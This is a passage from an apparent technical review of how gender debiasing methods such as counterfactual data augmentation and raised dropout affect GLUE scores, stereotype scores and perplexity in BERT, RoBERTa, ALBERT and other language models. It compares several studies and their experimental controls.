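Fatemi and colleagues argue that tasks with a lot of training data depend less on the quality of pre-training. With batches of 32 examples, one pass through MNLI takes more than 12,000 steps, against 78 for RTE, so fine-tuning on MNLI can repair far more damage. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they improved BERT's pre-training. Scores rose by 4.2 points on RTE and 1.2 on CoLA but did not change on MNLI.

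The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, though, because MRPC has less than half as many training examples as CoLA, but its score fell by only 2.6 points. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, describe MRPC and QQP as generally robust to a change in the kind of text a model was trained on. Both tasks involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and counting shared words may help a lot with that, but it can't help with CoLA, which involves judging whether a single sentence is grammatical.

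Fatemi and colleagues also suggest that CoLA and RTE are especially sensitive to a lack of pre-training data, so the small debiasing corpus hurt scores on them most. Results from ordinary pre-training make this less convincing. Liu and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa for 100,000 steps on either 16 or 160 GB of text. The model trained on 16 GB scored 66.3 on CoLA and 84.5 on RTE, compared with 66.1 and 82.7 for the model trained on 160 GB.

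Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, tested RoBERTa models pre-trained on between one million and 30 billion words. With 100 million words, models came within 9 points of human performance at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and more text added only 6 points. Scores on harder tasks, including RTE, improved fastest beyond a billion words. Too little text might therefore explain a low score on RTE. It is less likely to explain the score on CoLA, which tests grammar and fell even further, because 6.1 GB is roughly a billion words and should be enough to learn grammar well.

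BERT, which was pre-trained on only 16 GB of text, scored 54.0 on CoLA and 69.4 on RTE in the same team's tests. The debiased RoBERTa is well below BERT on both, although it is still ahead on the other six tasks. So the second phase damaged abilities that a model normally acquires from much less text than RoBERTa was trained on, rather than only cancelling the benefit of the extra text.

### The same sentences without the swaps

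The debiasing corpus differs from RoBERTa's original text because it is a narrow selection of sentences and because half of them have swapped genders. To separate the two effects, Fatemi and colleagues repeated the training on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any words. The GLUE average fell to 81.4. The selection and the further training therefore account for 5.1 points of the 6.3-point fall, and swapping accounts for only about 1.1 more.

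| Task | Lost without swapping | Further loss with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 23.9 | 1.3 |
| RTE | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| MRPC | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| STS-B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other four tasks, total | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Effect on the average | 5.1 | 1.1 |

Two earlier reports from Amazon show a similar pattern without debiasing. Arumae and colleagues compared BERT with BioBERT, a version that other researchers had trained further on biomedical papers. BioBERT scored lower than BERT on CoLA (37.8 against 57.8) and RTE (60.3 against 65.0), but slightly higher on MRPC.

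Arumae and Bhatia (2020), at Amazon, trained the base version of RoBERTa on biomedical papers in *CALM*, and its average accuracy on CoLA, SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE fell from 87.6 to 83.0. They also measured the forgetting directly and found that the model's perplexity on general text rose from 1.89 to 7.66. Fatemi and colleagues did not report perplexity, so their evidence of forgetting comes only from tasks that involve fine-tuning.

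If CoLA is converted to accuracy as above, training on the unswapped sentences lowered RoBERTa's score on the same five tasks by about 4.6 points, the same as training on the biomedical papers did. A loss this large is surprising because English Wikipedia was part of RoBERTa's original training data, so the model had probably seen most of these sentences before. Bethune and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia caused far less forgetting than further training on text unlike the original training data.

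One possible cause is that the debiasing corpus consists of sentences taken out of their articles, while RoBERTa learned from continuous passages of up to 512 tokens. When Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT on pairs of single sentences instead of longer passages, its accuracy was 1.1 points lower on MNLI and 0.8 points lower on SST-2. They suspected that the model could not learn how distant parts of a text relate. This could matter for RTE, where the model has to connect two pieces of text, but it doesn't explain the collapse on CoLA, which consists of single sentences.

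Training RoBERTa for the same 100,000 steps on ordinary passages from Wikipedia, or from all of its original sources, would help to show whether the training procedure or the choice of sentences caused the fall. The cause would be the procedure if the model again lost five points, and the choice of sentences if it lost almost nothing. The control without swapping can't distinguish these causes, because its text differs from the swapped text only in pronouns and other gendered words.

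### What swapping adds

Fatemi and colleagues looked for mistakes in the swapped text that might explain part of the fall on GLUE. They read 500 sentences and found no grammatical errors such as "he are". In a larger sample, they found a few sentences with rare gendered nouns, such as "spinster", that were missing from their word list. The program had changed the pronoun but not the noun, so the text referred to a spinster as "he". They suggest that such mismatches contributed to the fall on CoLA.

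This explanation can account for little of the fall, because comparison with the control shows that swapping accounts for only 1.3 of the 25.2 points lost on CoLA. Obvious errors are also rare. A check of 500 sentences found none, which suggests that fewer than about 0.6% of sentences contain one.

Personal names may cause more mismatches than rare nouns. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with neutral codes before swapping, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". Fatemi and colleagues don't mention this step. Without it, the swapped sentence would be "John went to her house", which is grammatical but suggests that the house belongs to someone else. Wikipedia sentences about professions often name the person, so the corpus could contain many such mismatches. They might harm RTE, where most of the extra loss occurred, because a model often has to keep track of who did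 what in that task. Nobody has tested this, and a loss of 6.2 points on 277 items may be partly noise.

### The loss came before the gain

The team also tested the model during training, on GLUE and on Winogender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations.

| Steps | GLUE average | Winogender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5 | 50.9 |
| 20,000 | 82.7 | 51.6 |
| 50,000 | 80.7 | 54.6 |
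| 100,000 | 80.2 | 57.3 |

By step 20,000, the model had reached 60% of its eventual loss on GLUE but only 11% of its eventual gain on Winogender. In the second half of the run, GLUE fell by 0.5 points while Winogender rose by 2.7. By these measures, stopping early would not have been worthwhile. In the two-weight example above, by contrast, most of the benefit came in the first few steps and much of the damage came later.

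It is doubtful, however, that the Winogender figures measure bias. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote the test so that only the gender of the pronoun varies between versions of a sentence. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and other versions have "he" or "they". The pronoun always refers to the paramedic, so a program that changes its answer with the pronoun is relying on a stereotype.

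Fatemi and colleagues first trained each model for one pass on another set of ambiguous pronouns. They then replaced the pronoun in each Winogender sentence with a blank and had the model choose which of the two nouns fitted better. They say this removes the only gendered word, so the "he" and "she" versions become identical. The score would then mostly reflect how well the model uses the rest of the sentence. Random choice gives 50%, so the original RoBERTa could hardly do the task, and the debiased model was only somewhat better. In the original validation of the test, 95% of people's answers matched the intended ones.

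RoBERTa's score may therefore have risen from 50.9 to 57.3 because it got better at sentences about professions after seeing millions of them. On two other sets of ambiguous pronouns that aren't about professions, its accuracy rose by less than one point. Rudinger and colleagues point out that even a perfect score on Winogender wouldn't prove that a model is unbiased, which is also true of the other bias tests.

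A more direct test exists only for BERT. The team had the model fill the blank in sentences such as "___ is a registered nurse" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Over 303 professions, the average gap fell from 0.44 to 0.16 after training all parameters. For "nurse", the gap in favour of "she" fell less, from about 0.7 to about 0.5.

### A shorter run on BERT

BERT lost much less on GLUE than RoBERTa. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT-base on their corpus for 10,000 steps, and its average fell from 82.0 to 81.3. The largest losses were 2.0 points on CoLA, 1.6 on MRPC and 1.4 on QNLI. RTE, which had fallen sharply in RoBERTa, rose by 0.4. Fatemi and colleagues count six tasks with a loss, but their published scores show five, since STS-B stayed at 88.0.

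The team attributes BERT's smaller loss to a run only a tenth as long and a debiasing corpus closer in size and source to BERT's original text. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects because BERT and RoBERTa differed in both respects. RoBERTa had already lost 3.8 points by step 20,000, so a run of 10,000 steps might have lowered its score by only a point or two. RoBERTa may also have had less spare capacity, as the work of Marek and colleagues suggests. A BERT run of 100,000 steps, or a RoBERTa score at step 10,000, would have made the comparison far more informative.

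BERT's accuracy on Winogender also barely moved, from 50 to 50.7, so by that test the short run did little to reduce bias. But if the team measured the gap between "he" and "she" on the same model, which seems likely, 10,000 steps removed nearly two thirds of it and lowered the GLUE score by 0.7 points. Whether forgetting comes before debiasing therefore depends on which bias test one trusts.

### Noise, and the limits of one recipe

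Fatemi and colleagues report averages over five seeds but not how much the five results varied, which matters most for RTE. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also used five seeds and found a variance in accuracy of 18.22 on RTE (a standard deviation of 4.3 points), compared with 0.07 on QQP. If the scores here varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 18.2-point fall on RTE is nearly seven times that and can't plausibly be chance. The 6.2 points that swapping added to the fall are only a little over twice the standard error, so the effect of swapping itself is much less certain.

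An average can also be low because a few runs failed completely. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traced much of the variation between seeds to runs in which the gradients become so small that the model stops learning. A model that never learns CoLA scores about 0. If two of the five runs had failed in this way and the other three had matched the original model, the average would be 38.5, close to the reported 38.9. In that case the second phase would have made RoBERTa harder to fine-tune, and its knowledge of grammar might still be intact.

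The published figures don't rule this out, but some make it less likely. Choosing the best learning rate for each task should favour rates at which few runs fail. CoLA scores were also almost the same in every run that trained all parameters: 38.9 with swapping, 40.2 without it, and 39.3 in a variant with extra word vectors for the professions. Publishing the individual scores, preferably from more runs, would settle the matter. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used 20 seeds per model on RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

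The choice of learning rate also makes all the scores a little too high, because the team picked the rate with the best average on the same development sets they used for the final scores. Models with noisier results gain more from this, so the practice is more likely to have hidden some of the loss than to have exaggerated it.

Experiments that use different tests can miss a loss of this kind. Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, trained RoBERTa further on scientific abstracts in five stages and concluded that such models are robust against catastrophic forgetting. After the last stage, accuracy had fallen from 92.7% to 92.1% on QNLI and from 93.4% to 92.9% on a tweet sentiment test. But in the debiasing experiment, the QNLI score did not change, and the score on SST-2, the GLUE sentiment task, fell by only 0.7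 points. Cossu and colleagues did not test on CoLA or RTE, so their results do not rule out large losses on those tasks.

The evidence here that debiasing by training all parameters causes catastrophic forgetting comes from one corpus and one set of training choices. The team reports no results for another learning rate in the second phase, a corpus that keeps the surrounding text, or a second training run from a different seed. The five seeds apply only to fine-tuning, so every RoBERTa score in the main comparison comes from a single debiased model. The experiment shows that a second phase at a low learning rate, on text from a familiar source, can ruin a model's performance on small tasks, but not that it usually does. Meade and colleagues, who stopped after 2,000 steps, found much smaller changes.

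## Two studies in which most debiased models kept their benchmark scores

Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing techniques on four models and concluded that debiasing has little effect on GLUE scores. A year earlier, Webster and colleagues had reported almost unchanged accuracy for a BERT model trained on gender-swapped text. These results conflict less than they seem to with the six-point fall that Fatemi and colleagues measured in RoBERTa, because Meade and colleagues trained only briefly and Webster and colleagues' model had no second phase of training.

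### Four models and a tenth of Wikipedia

Meade and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT, a 2019 variant of BERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its base version has about 12 million weights, compared with 108 million for BERT.

Only two of the five techniques, two-sided CDA and increased dropout, retrain the model. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, and developers normally use it to prevent overfitting. Webster and colleagues had suggested raising the dropout rate to weaken unwanted associations between words. Raising the rate requires no word list, so the dropout models train on unaltered text. The other three techniques do not change the model's weights. INLP and SentenceDebias remove gender-related directions from the model's internal representations, and Self-Debias adjusts word probabilities as the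 model generates text.

For CDA and dropout, the team trained each model on 10% of English Wikipedia for 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each. They then fine-tuned on all nine GLUE tasks with one fixed learning rate and averaged three runs. The table gives the team's averages for CDA and the same averages recomputed without WNLI.

| Model | Original | After CDA | Original, no WNLI | After CDA, no WNLI |
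|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | 77.52 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa | 81.28 | 80.97 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| ALBERT | 79.10 | 78.08 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | 74.21 | 76.7 | 78.2 |

The small losses for BERT and RoBERTa come entirely from WNLI. Its development set has 71 items, and each model got about four fewer right after CDA. The original models were already guessing. BERT scored 43.66% (31 items) and RoBERTa 56.34% (40 items), the scores they would get if BERT always gave one label and RoBERTa always gave the other. Without WNLI, both models score slightly higher after CDA than before.

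The rises are too small to count as improvements. If RTE scores vary between seeds as much as they did in the experiment described earlier, that task alone adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the change in the eight-task average, which is as much as the gains. GPT-2 gained more, but over 70% of its gain came from CoLA, where its score rose from a poor 29.1 to 37.6.

A more recent comparison, *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025), found similar results for CDA and dropout on five models: two sizes of BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, the large RoBERTa and GPT-2. On average, CDA for gender raised GLUE scores by 0.45 points and dropout lowered them by 3.09. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, CDA raised the average by 1.37 points and dropout lowered it by 0.42.

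The short second phase also did little to reduce bias. Meade and colleagues found that CDA lowered the gender stereotype score on StereoSet from 60.28 to 59.61 for BERT and from 66.32 to 64.43 for RoBERTa, but raised it from 62.65 to 64.02 for GPT-2. They also used SEAT, which tests whether a model represents gendered words as closer to some concepts, such as family or career, than to others. On SEAT, CDA made BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 more biased and only RoBERTa less biased. Training that changes a model this little would probably not lower its GLUE score much.

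### ALBERT, the exception

CDA damaged ALBERT far more than the GLUE average indicates. ALBERT's LM score on StereoSet fell by 12.66 points, from 89.77 to 77.11, losing nearly a third of its lead over random guessing. The team repeated the second phase with three seeds and got an average of 78.3, so the drop was not specific to one run. ALBERT's stereotype score improved by 4.08 points, the largest gain from CDA among the four models, but the improvement may be due to the damage to its language ability.

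With dropout, the LM score fell by nearly the same amount, 12.72 points, but this time GLUE fell too. CoLA dropped from 55.51 to 12.37 and RTE from 71.36 to 56.56, while no other task except WNLI changed by more than 1.3 points. Without WNLI, the GLUE average fell by 7.5 points, more than Fatemi and colleagues found for RoBERTa, and CoLA and RTE again accounted for nearly all of the drop.

ALBERT's LM score fell by nearly the same amount in both runs, even though the dropout run used no gender-swapped text, which suggests that further training itself harmed the model. One possible reason is that ALBERT's layers share weights. Each update changes all the layers at once, so training settings that are safe for BERT may be too aggressive for ALBERT. Its small size may also matter, since Bethune and colleagues found more forgetting in models with fewer weights. Meade and colleagues tested neither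 explanation.

They also don't report the three CoLA runs separately, so some may have failed, which *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* found can happen with ALBERT as well as BERT. But even if two runs had scored zero, an average of 12.37 means the third would have scored 37, which is still 18 points below the original model's score, so failed runs could explain much of the collapse but not all of it.

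### Webster and colleagues: from scratch or continued?

Webster and colleagues tested the large version of BERT, with 334 million weights, on three tasks: coreference (working out which noun a pronoun refers to), STS-B, and predicting a person's profession from a short biography from the web. They ran each task five times and also measured how strongly the model's answers depended on gender.

| BERT Large | Original | With dropout | With CDA |
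|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| STS-B, correlation with human ratings | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| Biographies, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gender correlation in coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gender correlation in STS-B | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

CDA lowered the coreference score by one point and did not lower scores on the other tasks. It nearly removed the average gender correlation in STS-B, although the correlation varied widely between runs. Dropout reduced the gender correlation in coreference more than CDA did, but it lowered accuracy on two tasks.

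But the two models in the table were trained very differently. The CDA model started from random weights and trained for a million steps, as the original BERT had. The dropout model started from the released BERT and trained for another 100,000 steps on a random sample of Wikipedia. The team released both, along with ALBERT versions, under the name Zari. On Hugging Face, FairNLP's *BERT Large Uncased (dropout)* and *ALBERT Large (dropout)* pages describe models that continued training from public weights, while its *ALBERT Large (CDA)* page and the matching BERT page describe pre-training from scratch. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) wrongly describes all four models as trained from scratch.

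The good CDA scores are not evidence that second-phase pre-training is safe, because those models started from random weights and had no earlier abilities to forget. Webster and colleagues also continued training some released models on swapped text. They tried one-sided CDA during development, and in their experiment with first names they trained BERT Large for 100,000 steps on two-sided data. They report only gender measures for these models, not accuracy.

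The CDA result shows that a model can learn well from swapped text, despite the errors that swapping introduces. The CDA model trained only on Wikipedia, without the books in BERT's original corpus, and still lost at most one point on any of the three tasks. When a model trained further loses much more than that, the second phase of training itself and a narrow choice of sentences are more likely causes than swapping. This fits the control experiment by Fatemi and colleagues, in which swapping accounted for only about a point of RoBERTa's loss. The three tasks do not include CoLA, though, so they might miss damage to the model's grammar.

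The dropout model is a better test of forgetting because it went through a long second phase of training on broad text. Its coreference score fell by five points. But the team did not continue training BERT at its normal dropout rate for comparison, so the higher rate, rather than the extra training, may have caused the loss.

This model's STS-B scores had a spread of 0.15 over five runs, which suggests that most runs went well and one or two went badly. For example, four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.55 would give the reported average and spread. In that case, dropout made the model harder to fine-tune but didn't lower its score when fine-tuning succeeded. Neither study reports whether the higher dropout rate stayed on during task fine-tuning, which could itself lower scores.

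ALBERT Large's accuracy changed by no more than one point on any of the three tasks, whether it was trained with dropout or CDA. Its dropout rate was 0.05, the same rate Meade and colleagues used for the smaller ALBERT, whose CoLA score fell by 43 points. The larger model may not have been damaged, or the tests may not have detected the damage. The smaller ALBERT's STS-B score fell by only half a point despite its large loss on CoLA.

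### Does task fine-tuning restore what was lost?

Meade and colleagues suggest two reasons why GLUE scores held up. The second phase may have done too little damage to matter, or fine-tuning may have helped the models relearn what they needed for each task. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two. For anyone who uses a model without fine-tuning it, a stable GLUE score is reassuring if the damage was small, but it is weak evidence of how well the model works if fine-tuning repaired the damage.

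Their own results show that GLUE scores can barely change when a model gets much worse at predicting words. SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5, yet its GLUE average fell by only 0.4 points. That technique doesn't alter the weights, so all of the model's original knowledge was still available during fine-tuning. CDA, which does alter the weights, raised perplexity to 35.3 while the GLUE average went up. This rise in perplexity is surprising because both the training text and the test text came from Wikipedia.

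Comparing the changes in LM score with those in GLUE (without WNLI) shows how poorly the two measures agree.

| Model | CDA: LM score | CDA: GLUE | Dropout: LM score | Dropout: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −1.1 | +0.5 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| ALBERT | −12.7 | −1.1 | −12.7 | −7.5 |
| GPT-2 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

ALBERT's LM score fell by the same amount under both techniques, but its GLUE loss was seven times larger with dropout. RoBERTa with dropout lost 6.0 points on CoLA and 5.5 on RTE, although its LM score hardly changed. Researchers who report only one of these measures can therefore miss damage that shows up in the other. Drechsel and Herbold also found that language modelling generally declined under debiasing while GLUE and SuperGLUE scores often stayed stable.

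The most direct evidence on repair comes from an experiment by Webster and colleagues, who limited how much of BERT Large could change during fine-tuning on STS-B. They froze more and more of its 24 layers, until only the last one and the output layer could learn, so the model increasingly had to rely on what it already represented. With few layers frozen, all the models did well, although the dropout model was unstable. Once more than about 16 were frozen, the dropout model gradually became less accurate, and the team concluded that it had lost some useful features, a loss that fine-tuning the whole model had hidden.

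This supports the conjecture by Meade and colleagues, but only for one model, one task and one debiasing technique. The CDA model stayed as accurate as the original BERT however many layers were frozen, but it was trained from scratch, so this result doesn't show whether a model trained further on CDA data would do the same. The coreference test also used a frozen model, with only a small network trained on top. That may be why it showed a clear loss for the dropout model in every run, while the STS-B test, in which the whole model was fine-tuned, gave scattered results.

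Fine-tuning does not restore everything, either. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* reports that fine-tuning BERT Large on RTE made the model worse at predicting missing words in WikiText-2, even in runs that learned RTE successfully. Most of the harm was in the upper layers, and restoring the original weights in about 10 of the 24 layers often undid it. Fine-tuning seems to rebuild what a particular task requires, and it can further weaken the general word prediction that the second phase may already have harmed.

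Fine-tuning also brings back some of the bias. Webster and colleagues tracked the gender correlation in STS-B during fine-tuning and saw it grow along with accuracy, although it stayed lower in the debiased models than in the original.

### What a GLUE average leaves out

A study that tests models on only one GLUE task can easily miss damage that other tasks would reveal. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) compared models before and after debiasing on SST-2 alone, found no significant difference, and concluded that debiasing does not degrade performance. But SST-2 scores barely change even when a model is badly damaged. When ALBERT's CoLA score collapsed under dropout, its SST-2 score rose by 0.1.

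A task's average score can also hide larger losses on some of its items. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) scored BERT separately on GLUE items that contain female, male or occupational words. CDA lowered the CoLA score by 1.36 points overall but by 3.42 on sentences with female words. It lowered the SST-2 score by 0.11 points overall and by 0.81 on sentences with female words.

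These figures concern a different procedure, since Kaneko and colleagues debiased the model during task fine-tuning and had no second phase. The differences are also small for groups of this size, with 174 sentences in the female group for CoLA and 187 for SST-2. Their sentence selection may also be faulty. They count male words in 722 of the 1,043 CoLA sentences and in every WNLI item, which is hard to believe unless the search also matched parts of words, such as the "he" in "the". They are still right that an average over items mostly unrelated to gender will dilute any harm to the items that do involve it.

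### Why RoBERTa lost so much more in the other study

Meade and colleagues and Fatemi and colleagues both trained the base version of RoBERTa on gender-swapped Wikipedia, so a difference between models can't explain why one team found no loss and the other a loss of 6.3 points. But the amount of training and the sentences used both differed greatly. In the table below, Fatemi and colleagues did the runs on profession sentences. The figure of 2.6 million for their BERT run assumes the same batch size as for RoBERTa.

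| Second phase | Text | Training sequences | GLUE change, no WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2,000 steps | a tenth of Wikipedia, swapped | 1.0 million | +0.5 |
| RoBERTa, 2,000 steps | a tenth of Wikipedia, swapped | 1.0 million | +0.4 |
| BERT, 10,000 steps | profession sentences, swapped | 2.6 million | −0.7 |
| RoBERTa, first 20,000 steps | profession sentences, swapped | 5.1 million | −3.8 |
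| RoBERTa, all 100,000 steps | profession sentences, swapped | 25.6 million | −6.3 |

The loss grows steadily with the number of sequences, so the length of training is the most natural explanation. Meade and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only as many sequences as the other run used in its first 4,000 steps. If the loss in the longer run built up evenly over its first 20,000 steps, it would have been about 0.8 points by step 4,000, which is hard to detect with three fine-tuning runs per task.

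The evidence for this is only partial. Measurements at three points in the longer run show that RoBERTa kept losing ability as training continued. But the first measurement came after five times as many sequences as the shorter run used in total, so the two studies don't overlap in the number of sequences at which they measured ability. The sequences may also have differed in length. The learning rate affects forgetting too, and Meade and colleagues don't state the one they used in their second phase.

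The choice of text is a plausible cause, but neither study isolates it. Meade and colleagues did not restrict their corpus to sentences about professions. If they followed Webster and colleagues closely, they also kept sentences with no gendered words, which would make their corpus much more like ordinary Wikipedia. The unswapped control by Fatemi and colleagues can't test this, because it used the same profession sentences for the same number of steps.

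The BERT Large model with dropout offers only limited evidence here, although it trained for a long time on broad text. At BERT's usual batch size, its 100,000 steps would have covered about 25.6 million sequences, the same as the longer RoBERTa run. It lost five points on coreference, so a broad corpus does not guarantee that a long second phase is harmless. But the raised dropout rate may have contributed to that loss, and Webster and colleagues did not test the model on CoLA or RTE.

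Differences in scoring are not the main cause. Fatemi and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate on each task, while Meade and colleagues used the same one throughout. This probably helps explain why the original RoBERTa scored 64.1 on CoLA and 78.4 on RTE in the Fatemi study but only 57.6 and 71.2 in the Meade study. The teams also used different metrics for MRPC and STS-B. But after the long second phase, RoBERTa scored 19 points below the lower of the two baselines on CoLA and 11 points below it on RTE.

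The two studies also have no bias test in common, so it is unclear whether they debiased RoBERTa to the same degree. Meade and colleagues may have avoided forgetting partly because they changed the model's associations less. A fair comparison would require training RoBERTa on each corpus to the same stereotype score before measuring its performance on GLUE.

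## An experiment that separates forgetting from the debiasing itself

A model's stereotype score can fall because training has weakened a stereotype, or because training has made the model worse at language in general. To tell these causes apart, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, trained two models on news text with its gendered words swapped, left alone or absent. The models were BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B, a left-to-right model from Meta with about a billion weights. Text without a single gendered word also brought BERT's stereotype score to 50, the ideal value. (The lead researcher, Guangliang Liu, is not the Liu who led the work on RoBERTa.)

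### Three kinds of news text

The team split a news collection into text with gendered words and text without any, then made a copy of the gendered text with those words swapped. They did not mix the originals back in, so the method is one-sided CDA. By default, they trained each model on 10,000 samples of one kind of text, because larger sets of swapped text had not made the models any fairer.

The swapped and unswapped sets differ only in their gendered words, so any difference between models trained on them comes from the swapping. Gender-free text can't directly teach a model which jobs or traits go with men or women, so if training on it changes the stereotype score, the change must be a side effect of the training.

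The team called the loss of the stereotype "selective forgetting" and measured it with StereoSet's stereotype score. The closer the score was to 50, the more of the stereotype they counted as forgotten. They called the loss of general language ability "overall forgetting" and measured it by perplexity. "Selective" is misleading, because a stereotype score of 50 doesn't show that the model has lost only the stereotype. The team also fine-tuned the models on SST-2, the film-review task in GLUE, to see how both kinds of forgetting affect later use.

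### What happened to BERT

| Training text | Stereotype score | Overall forgetting | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | reaches 50 and stays there | about the same as unswapped | about the same as unswapped |
| Unswapped | falls | about the same as swapped | about the same as swapped |
| Gender-free | reaches 50, then tends towards the opposite stereotype | much greater | much lower |

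Swapping the words made almost no difference to overall forgetting. This agrees with the control experiment on RoBERTa, in which training on unswapped sentences caused most of the loss on GLUE.

All three kinds of text lowered the stereotype score, even the unswapped news, which should have reinforced the stereotypes. The gender-free run shows that a real model's score can fall without debiasing, as Meade and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary model that answers at random. Researchers therefore can't attribute a fall in the score to training on swapped text unless they include a control run on unswapped text of the same length.

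The effect seems to require heavy training. When Meade and colleagues trained BERT for 2,000 steps on unaltered Wikipedia text with increased dropout, its gender score rose slightly, from 60.28 to 60.66.

Random guessing explains a score of 50, but not a drift towards the opposite stereotype. A small drift may be noise, however. Nadeem and colleagues put only a quarter of StereoSet's target terms in its development set, which leaves about 250 fill-in-the-blank items on gender, about as few as CrowS-Pairs has. With so few items, a score several points below 50 could be chance.

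A change in word frequencies could also produce the drift. One StereoSet item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped option and "determined" as the opposite. If "determined" is more common in news than in BERT's original text, training on news will make BERT more likely to predict it in any sentence. The stereotype score would then fall even if the model still associated girls with softness. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would apply to any debiasing corpus whose word frequencies differ from the original text's.

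The result for swapped text is also odd. A long run of one-sided CDA should take a model past balance, as Webster and colleagues sometimes found, but BERT settled at 50. The team counts this stability as evidence that swapping works. It may be, but a model that could no longer tell the options apart would also stay at 50. The LM score would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers have seen the same false improvement in newer models, including some debiased without further training. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the rate of unfair answers appeared to fall by 0.127, but 31% of the outputs could no longer be classified as fair or unfair. Alam attributed the fall to damage to the model and excluded the result.

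Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found a similar case among ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted one category of bias at a time and looked for effects on the others. In one of the three runs that most improved an untargeted category, the LM score fell by more than 20%.

### Does SST-2 follow perplexity?

BERT's SST-2 accuracy fell as its overall forgetting increased. Models trained on swapped and unswapped text had similar perplexity and similar accuracy, while gender-free text made both much worse, and using more of it did more damage. The team concludes that performance on later tasks depends on overall forgetting and has little to do with whether the model has lost its stereotypes.

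The comparison between kinds of text is the best evidence for this. Perplexity and accuracy also worsen together during a run, but that is much weaker evidence, because any two abilities that decline with training will appear linked.

SST-2 is also a poor choice for the only task, because RoBERTa's score on it barely changed when Fatemi and colleagues debiased the model. BERT's score fell visibly here, which suggests that the model was badly damaged, and its losses on CoLA or RTE may have been much larger.

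In Meade and colleagues' experiments, word prediction and GLUE scores often disagreed. The link that Liu's team found may therefore hold for long training on news text but not for debiasing in general.

### Gender in neutral phrases

The team suspected that swapping causes forgetting because it teaches the model unwanted associations. A swapped sentence about a cardiologist is meant to connect "cardiologist" with "she". But if the sentence also contains a phrase such as "give us a call this afternoon", training on it may connect "she" with that phrase too.

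To look for such associations, they took neutral phrases from Winogender, such as "pay with cash", and compared BERT's internal representation of each phrase with its representations of "he" and "she". Their measure was

gender information = max(similarity to "she", similarity to "he")

Training on swapped text consistently lowered this number below its value in the original BERT. Training on unswapped text lowered it at first, but it later jumped above the original value. The team attributes the jump to overfitting on stereotyped text.

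They think these results support their suspicion, but the results fit it badly. If swapping had attached gender to neutral phrases, the number should have risen with swapped text. Gender-free text also caused the most forgetting, although it contains no "he" or "she" to attach to neutral phrases.

The measure is flawed because it takes the larger of the two similarities instead of the gap between them. A phrase with a similarity of 0.6 to both pronouns scores 0.6, while a phrase with 0.5 for "she" and 0.1 for "he" scores only 0.5, although only the second leans towards a gender. A fall in the measure may therefore mean only that the phrases have moved away from both pronouns.

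### Two remedies that failed

The team next tried to reduce overall forgetting while keeping the lower stereotype score. They first added gender-free news to the 10,000 swapped samples, citing Webster and colleagues as a precedent for training on a broader corpus. Every mixture brought BERT's stereotype score close to 50. But perplexity rose with each addition, and SST-2 accuracy fell from its best with the swapped text alone to its worst with the largest mixture.

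This doesn't show that replay fails, because the added news was not a sample of the text BERT had learned from. The additions may also have lengthened the training. With 16 samples per batch, one pass takes 625 steps for 10,000 samples and 1,250 for 20,000. If every mixture got the same number of passes, as seems likely, the weights were updated many more times with the larger ones. But extra steps can't be the whole cause, since gender-free text did more damage than swapped text even when the sets were the same size.

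The second remedy penalized changes in the model's predictions. The team added the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the loss, which measures how much the model's word probabilities differ from those of the original model. They multiplied it by a coefficient of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. For BERT, all three coefficients gave a satisfactory stereotype score, but perplexity and SST-2 accuracy were about the same as without the penalty.

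A short calculation suggests why the penalty did so little. Suppose the original model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in sentences about nurses, and "she" fills only 10% of the blanks in the swapped text. If the penalty applies to these same sentences and takes its usual form, the total loss is smallest when the probability of "she" is

p = (0.1 + c × 0.9) / (1 + c)

where c is the coefficient.

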